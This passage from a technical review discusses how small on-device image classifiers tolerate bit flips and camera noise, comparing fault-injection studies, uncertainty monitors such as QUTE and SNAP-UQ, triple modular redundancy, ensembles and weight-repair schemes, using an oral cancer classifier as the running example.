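The fault setting is far from realistic. An injection probability of 10% means that one value in ten has a flipped bit, which in this test is always the sign bit. MobileNetV2 would have about 350,000 weights with the wrong sign at once. Particles at ground level would take about 500 million years to cause that many errors, even in a device that never reloaded its weights. Low-voltage memory can have very many errors, but they don't fall only on sign bits. *RAPID-DNN* describes 10% as a stress test.

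With random bit positions and a probability of 1%, the bit error rate is about 0.06%, which can occur in low-voltage memory. At this rate, the accuracy gain is only 0.48 to 1.26 percentage points, or two to six more correct answers on the 512 test pictures.

It is also unclear why moving a layer helps. *RAPID-DNN* gives no separate fault rates for the two accelerators, and both use 16-bit integers. If they fail equally often and in the same way, faults should affect a layer equally on either one. The method makes sense when one part of a chip has error correction or a higher voltage and another doesn't, but a designer would need measured fault rates for both parts.

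*AFarePart* reports its largest accuracy gain for AlexNet, which rose 27.7 percentage points, from 41.5% to 69.2%, with faults in both weights and inputs. On average, the method took about 9.7% more time and 4.3% more energy, but these increases varied widely. In the same test, SqueezeNet, a much smaller network, needed 6.0 millijoules per image instead of 4.3.

The faults in *AFarePart* are extremely frequent but small. Each of the lowest four bits in a 16-bit value flips with a probability of 20%, which moves the value by at most 15 steps. Rounding the same value to 8 bits can move it by 128 steps, and most networks tolerate that easily. In *RAPID-DNN*, flips in the lowest four bits of one value in ten left average accuracy unchanged at about 80.4%. The large losses in *AFarePart* may come from a number format whose range is much wider than that of the weights, which would make even the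 low bits significant. If so, a tighter range would be a simpler remedy than moving layers. *AFarePart* acknowledges that errors in the top bits need other protection.

*AFarePart* can also reassign layers during use when accuracy drops by more than 1%. A deployed device doesn't know the correct labels of new pictures, so it would have to measure accuracy on stored, labelled ones. Even a single stored picture can reveal a fault, because an INT8 network should produce exactly the same scores for it every time. Running this test after every 100 pictures adds 1% to the work, but it misses faults that don't change that picture's scores.

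### Noisy photographs

None of these checks on memory or arithmetic can detect noise in a photograph. In the small layer above, suppose noise changes the second input from 2 to 4. The outputs become 2, 25 and −7, which add up to 20. The column sums give 0 × 3 + 5 × 4, which is also 20. The check passes because the device's arithmetic on the noisy input is correct. A memory checksum passes too, since noise leaves the weights unchanged.

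The most direct remedy is to check the image for noise before classifying it. For salt-and-pepper noise, the program can count black or white pixels that differ sharply from all their neighbours. If 2% of the pixels in a 5-megapixel photograph are damaged, there are about 100,000 damaged pixels, far more than the number of such isolated pixels an ordinary scene is likely to contain. The count needs only three rows of the image in memory at a time, but it has to run before the image is resized, because resizing spreads the specks. The program can estimate sensor noise from small differences between neighbouring pixels in smooth areas, or from the camera's exposure time and ISO setting.

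A photograph that fails the quality check should be retaken where possible. Rejecting every noisy photograph would waste those that still show the lesion clearly.

The network's confidence offers another clue, but it falls too little when the picture is bad. Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, measured this on four sizes of a small ResNet, using clean and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

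| Blocks of layers | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 20% | 3 points | 28 points |
| 2 | 78% | 21% | 3 points | 25 points |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 4 points | 25 points |
| 4 | 89% | 25% | 6 points | 43 points |

If nearly all of the gap between confidence and accuracy is overconfidence, the largest network was about 68% confident on corrupted pictures, but 25% of its answers were correct. The smaller networks were less overconfident, which is a modest advantage for edge devices.

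Ghanathe and Wilton improve the estimate by adding several small output layers to the end of the network and averaging their predictions. During training, each extra output learns from a different depth of the network, so that they don't all make the same mistakes. In one comparison, the added layers used 8,200 parameters, compared with 397,000 for an earlier method. On a microcontroller, their design was on average 31% faster than competing methods.

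*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts each layer's activations from those of earlier layers and treats a large mismatch as a warning, all in a single run of the network. It typically needs 40 to 60% less flash than methods that combine several predictions, and it is 25 to 35% faster. Its AUROC for detecting failures is about 0.9, which means that, given one wrong and one correct answer, it rates the wrong one as more doubtful about 90% of the time.

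That still leaves many errors. If the warning scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the wrong answers also flags about 17% of the correct ones. For a classifier with 86.6% accuracy, 1,000 photographs would produce about 107 justified warnings and 144 false ones, and 27 wrong answers would go unflagged.

Detecting that accuracy has dropped over a series of pictures is harder still. *TCUQ* (2025) combines low confidence with a measure of how inconsistent the network's responses are over time. On corrupted handwritten digits, it reached an average precision of 0.66, against 0.63 for an ensemble built from early outputs and 0.55 for one built from separate networks. About one in three of TCUQ's alarms was false, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds.

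A confidence monitor may also miss the most important failure in the oral cancer study, where heavy noise made the network classify almost every image as non-suspicious. If the network's confidence stays high when this happens, only a check on the image itself will detect the problem.

Low confidence or strange activations can also come from a damaged weight, so a monitor of this kind can't identify the cause alone. Combining it with the other checks narrows the possibilities:

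| Weight checksum | Stored test picture | New photograph | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Any result | Any result | Damaged weights | Reload the layer |
| Passes | Wrong scores | Any result | Fault in the arithmetic or the program | Restart, and stop if it returns |
| Passes | Correct scores | Poor quality | Noise or faulty pixels | Clean the picture or take another |
| Passes | Correct scores | Good quality, low confidence | Difficult picture or a brief fault | Classify the same file again |

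In the last case, different scores on the second run suggest a brief fault. If the scores are the same, the picture is probably difficult, and a person should look at it.

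## Ensembles and duplicate models

A device can run more than one network on each photograph and combine the answers. Copies with the same weights give different answers only when one has a fault. The usual arrangement, triple modular redundancy (TMR), runs three copies and takes the majority answer. An ensemble combines networks with different weights, such as networks trained from different random starting weights. Its members make partly different mistakes even on working hardware, so combining them can raise accuracy as well as protect against faults.

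### Noise reaches every member

All members see the same noisy photograph, so the noise tends to push their scores in the same direction. Suppose noise shifts each member's margin by a random amount with variance σ², and the shifts of any two members have correlation ρ. The average of M members then has variance

[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

Identical copies have a ρ of 1, so the variance stays at σ² however many copies the device runs. If ρ is 0.6, three members reduce the variance to 0.73σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.6σ². For a picture with a margin of 0.7 and a noise shift with a standard deviation of 0.35, three such members cut the share of wrong labels from 2.3% to about 1.0%.

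Taking three photographs can work better than running three networks. Most sensor noise is new in each exposure, so averaging one network's scores over three photographs cuts the variance to σ²/3 and the error rate in this example to 0.03%. This takes as much computation as running three networks, but the device stores only one set of weights. Fixed-pattern noise is the same in every photograph, so averaging doesn't remove it. Neither method helps if noise pushes the average margin below zero, as strong salt-and-pepper noise probably did for most of the lesions in the oral cancer test.

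### Faults can be independent

Flips in separate memories need not coincide. If each of three copies is wrong through a fault 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

Comparing two copies of a model can reveal a fault but not which copy has it. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes a two-network system of this kind, which outputs "undecided" when the networks disagree.

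Anything the copies share limits the benefit. If a shared part fails 0.1% of the time, the total failure rate is about 0.13%, more than four times the ideal figure. Several parts can be shared:

- **Layers:** If three networks use the same first layers, a damaged weight there sends the same wrong activations to all of them.
- **Memory and circuits:** A voltage dip can damage three copies in one memory block. Copies that take turns on one accelerator use the same multipliers, so a permanent fault there affects them all.
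- **The voter:** A fault in the final step can spoil three correct answers. *Pattern-based Modeling of High-Performance Computing Resilience* (2017) gives this step its own failure probability.

Averaging scores can also let one faulty copy outweigh two healthy ones. With FP32 scores, a single value of 10³⁷ determines the result. The size of that value does not affect a majority vote or the median.

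Averaging probabilities limits each copy's influence, but one faulty copy can still change the result. Suppose two healthy copies each give the correct class 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, while a faulty third copy gives the runner-up 1.0. The runner-up then has the higher total, 1.6 to 1.2. To outweigh such a fault, the correct class needs an average lead of more than 0.5 in the two healthy copies.

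### Three different networks on one chip

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Error Tolerant Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs With Ensemble Learning*, ran small networks side by side on a Xilinx Zynq-7000, a programmable chip. One ensemble combined ResNets with 20, 32 and 44 layers. They compared it with the 110-layer version on CIFAR-10:

| System | Accuracy, no fault | Accuracy, one network stopped | Chip resources |
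|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-110 | 92.7% | No answer | 1 |
| Three copies of ResNet-110 | 92.7% | 92.7% | About 3 |
| Three different small ResNets | About 94% | Above 93% | 0.75 to 1.7, depending on the resource |

The ensemble took about as long per picture as one ResNet-110 because its members ran in parallel. A plain microcontroller would have to run them one after another.

Gao and colleagues flipped bits in the memory that configures the chip's circuits, not in the weights. For a single small ResNet, 12 to 13% of the flips that affected its calculations reduced accuracy to around 10%. The ensemble's accuracy nearly always stayed above 90% when one member had a flip. Ordinary microcontrollers have no such memory, so the exact figures don't apply to them.

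Healthy INT8 copies of a model give exactly the same scores, so any difference indicates a fault. Ensemble members disagree even when healthy, so Gao and colleagues' combiner instead ignores a member that returns its output too early or too late, or that disagrees with the group on five images in a row.

The second rule could cause false alarms in a camera. If a healthy member disagrees on 10% of pictures at random, five disagreements in a row occur about once every 111,000 pictures, or every 31 hours at one picture a second. Successive pictures from a fixed camera look alike, so such runs would be more common in practice.

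The combiner was itself a weak point. Of the 27,385 configuration bits that define it, 4,255 changed at least one label when flipped, and about a fifth of those cut accuracy below 40%. Gao and colleagues added a second combiner. When the two disagree, the system takes the label with the higher total score, because every harmful fault had lowered the total. This restored full accuracy in all their tests and used very little of the chip.

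### Repairing one network from another

*NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) combines an ensemble with repair on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with 4 GB of memory. It stores two differently trained networks and the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. If the weights are 75 and −20, the stored sum is 55. When a sum no longer matches, a checksum shows which network has changed, and the device recovers the lost weight as 55 − (−20) = 75. The undamaged network can keep classifying during the repair.

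They compared this with three identical copies and with a checksum that triggers a reload from disk. The accuracies and times are for MobileNetV3 without faults, and the memory figures are for ResNets:

| Method | Extra memory | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time relative to three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 200% | 86.2% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
| Checksum and reload | About 2% | 86.2% | 57.1% | 0.5 |
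| Two networks and their sum | 201% | 88.9% | 64.3% | 0.5 |

The second network clearly improves accuracy, but the checksum allows repair at the same speed with almost no extra memory. However, reloading from disk made the checksum method miss some deadlines at four pictures a second. These delays matter if bit flips are frequent, but not for a camera that suffers one flip in a century.

Rajagede and colleagues left out error-correcting memory because many devices lack it and because it can't handle many flips. The second reason is weaker, since error correction would have coped well with the bit error rates they tested. At their highest rate, 0.00001, an FP32 ResNet-20 has about 86 wrong bits. The chance that at least two of them share a 64-bit word is only about 3%, so error correction would usually repair them all.

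The repair method works only if the faults in a layer are confined to one network or to the sums. At the same bit error rate, the largest layers of ResNet-20 would have about 12 flips in each of the three arrays, and the device could not recover those layers. The method therefore suits a fault in one block of memory better than flips scattered across memory. Rounding can also prevent exact recovery of FP32 weights. INT8 sums avoid this problem if they wrap around at 8 bits.

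Voting on copies of the weights instead of on answers requires only one run of the network. Baldi and colleagues estimate that storing every weight three times takes 200% more resources. Storing three copies of only the sensitive 6% of bits in their larger network would add 12%, about as much as error correction for every bit. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) also copies only the critical weights, which it finds by tracing how much each contributes to the output. *ESupNNet* (2026) uses a separate supervising network to detect errors in the parameters.

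Bit-by-bit voting across three copies can handle error rates that are too high for ordinary error correction. At a bit error rate of 1%, only 0.03% of the bits remain wrong after the vote. But voting makes little sense as a way to save energy with low-voltage memory. If each access uses 30% less energy, reading three copies still takes 2.1 times as much energy as reading one at normal voltage.

### Several outputs on one network

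Early-exit ensembles save memory by sharing most of the network. An early exit is a small output layer attached partway through, so one run produces several predictions. Ghanathe and Wilton found that simple exits after the first and second blocks of a small ResNet were 60% and 71% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 84% for the final output. Their design, QUTE, avoids this loss by placing all its outputs at the end of the network.

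They measured four designs on an STM32F767ZI microcontroller. The energy figures below multiply their times by the chip's typical power of 285 milliwatts:

| Design | Accuracy | Program size | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 83% | 344 KB | 58 ms | 16.5 mJ |
| QUTE | 85% | 355 KB | 60 ms | 17.0 mJ |
| Early exits with extra layers | 85% | 736 KB | 65 ms | 18.6 mJ |
| Two separate networks | 88% | 423 KB | 116 ms | 33.1 mJ |

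Two separate networks were the most accurate but used twice the energy. The second network added only 79 KB because most of the file is program code, but the pair was still 1.9 KB too large for a smaller microcontroller with 256 KB of flash. QUTE fitted in 201 KB and took 298 milliseconds, using about 7.5 millijoules at that chip's typical power.

QUTE responds to noise mainly by becoming less confident. Gaussian noise lowered its average confidence by 20%, compared with at most 13% for four single networks of different sizes. One of those networks became slightly more confident. QUTE's larger drop helps a monitor detect bad pictures, but it doesn't show that QUTE labels more of them correctly.

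QUTE should offer little protection against bit flips, because a damaged weight in the shared part of the network affects every output. Ghanathe and Wilton did not test this. Exits kept at different depths are partly independent, since a flip in a late layer can't affect an earlier exit, but the earlier exits are less accurate.

Later designs by Lamaakal and colleagues and in *TCUQ* do not use an ensemble. *Adaptive AI* (2026) uses multiple exits to save energy in vision devices.

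### Three small networks or one large one

Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, compared one wide network with several thinner ones that had the same total number of parameters. A network's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so sixteen networks a quarter as wide use as much memory as the single wide one. On CIFAR-100, the sixteen thin networks reached 82.5% accuracy and the wide one reached 80.6%. Splitting the network improved accuracy at every memory budget except several of the smallest.

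The wide network in that example has 36.8 million parameters, far more than a lightweight classifier. The ResNets on the Zynq chip are closer to that class in size. The three small ones have about 1.4 million parameters in total, compared with about 1.7 million for ResNet-110, so the more accurate ensemble also used less weight memory. But CIFAR-10 is an easy task. On ImageNet, shrinking STResNet to a fifth of its size reduced accuracy by about 21 points, which would be hard to recover with an ensemble.

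Thin networks also need less working memory if they run one after another. When three networks share a fixed parameter budget, each is about 58% as wide as the single network, and its activations shrink by roughly the same proportion. The total number of multiplications stays about the same.

Splitting the memory among three small networks that vote can also reduce failures from bit flips. If the weights suffer an average of 0.03 ruinous flips between reloads, one large network fails 3% of the time. Each of three small networks in the same memory fails 1% of the time, and two or more fail together, defeating the majority vote, only 0.03% of the time. The advantage shrinks as errors become common. With an average of three ruinous flips, the large network fails 95% of the time and the majority vote 69%. The advantage also shrinks if small networks are more sensitive per bit, as Baldi and colleagues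 found for their particle-detector network.

Ponzina, Peon Quiros and Burg (2021) tested this kind of split under memory errors in *E2CNN*. They pruned a network, filled the freed memory with more pruned networks, trained each one separately and combined their outputs by voting. In simulations of memory run at reduced voltage or refreshed less often, the ensembles saved up to 60% of the energy for MobileNet with little loss of accuracy. *Using ensemble learning to improve radiation tolerance of CNNs in space applications* (Ponzina) reports up to 5.48% higher accuracy than with single networks in a later test on estimating a satellite's position and orientation.

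For the oral cancer classifier's 4.9 MB of INT8 weights, the choices at equal memory would be:

| Design | Weights per network | Effect on noise errors | After one harmful flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 4.9 million | None | Wrong answers until a reload |
| One network with error correction | 4.4 million | None | The memory corrects the bit |
| Three different networks | 1.6 million | Some averaging, but weaker members | The other two usually outvote it |
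| Three identical copies | 1.6 million | None, and a weaker network | The other two outvote it |

No published experiment seems to compare these designs at equal memory under both camera noise and bit flips. For isolated flips, error correction is the more efficient use of memory, because it takes only 11% of the memory away from the network, while keeping three copies takes two thirds. Three different networks are worth considering only if they match the large network's sensitivity on clean and noisy photographs, which a developer can check before testing any bit flips.
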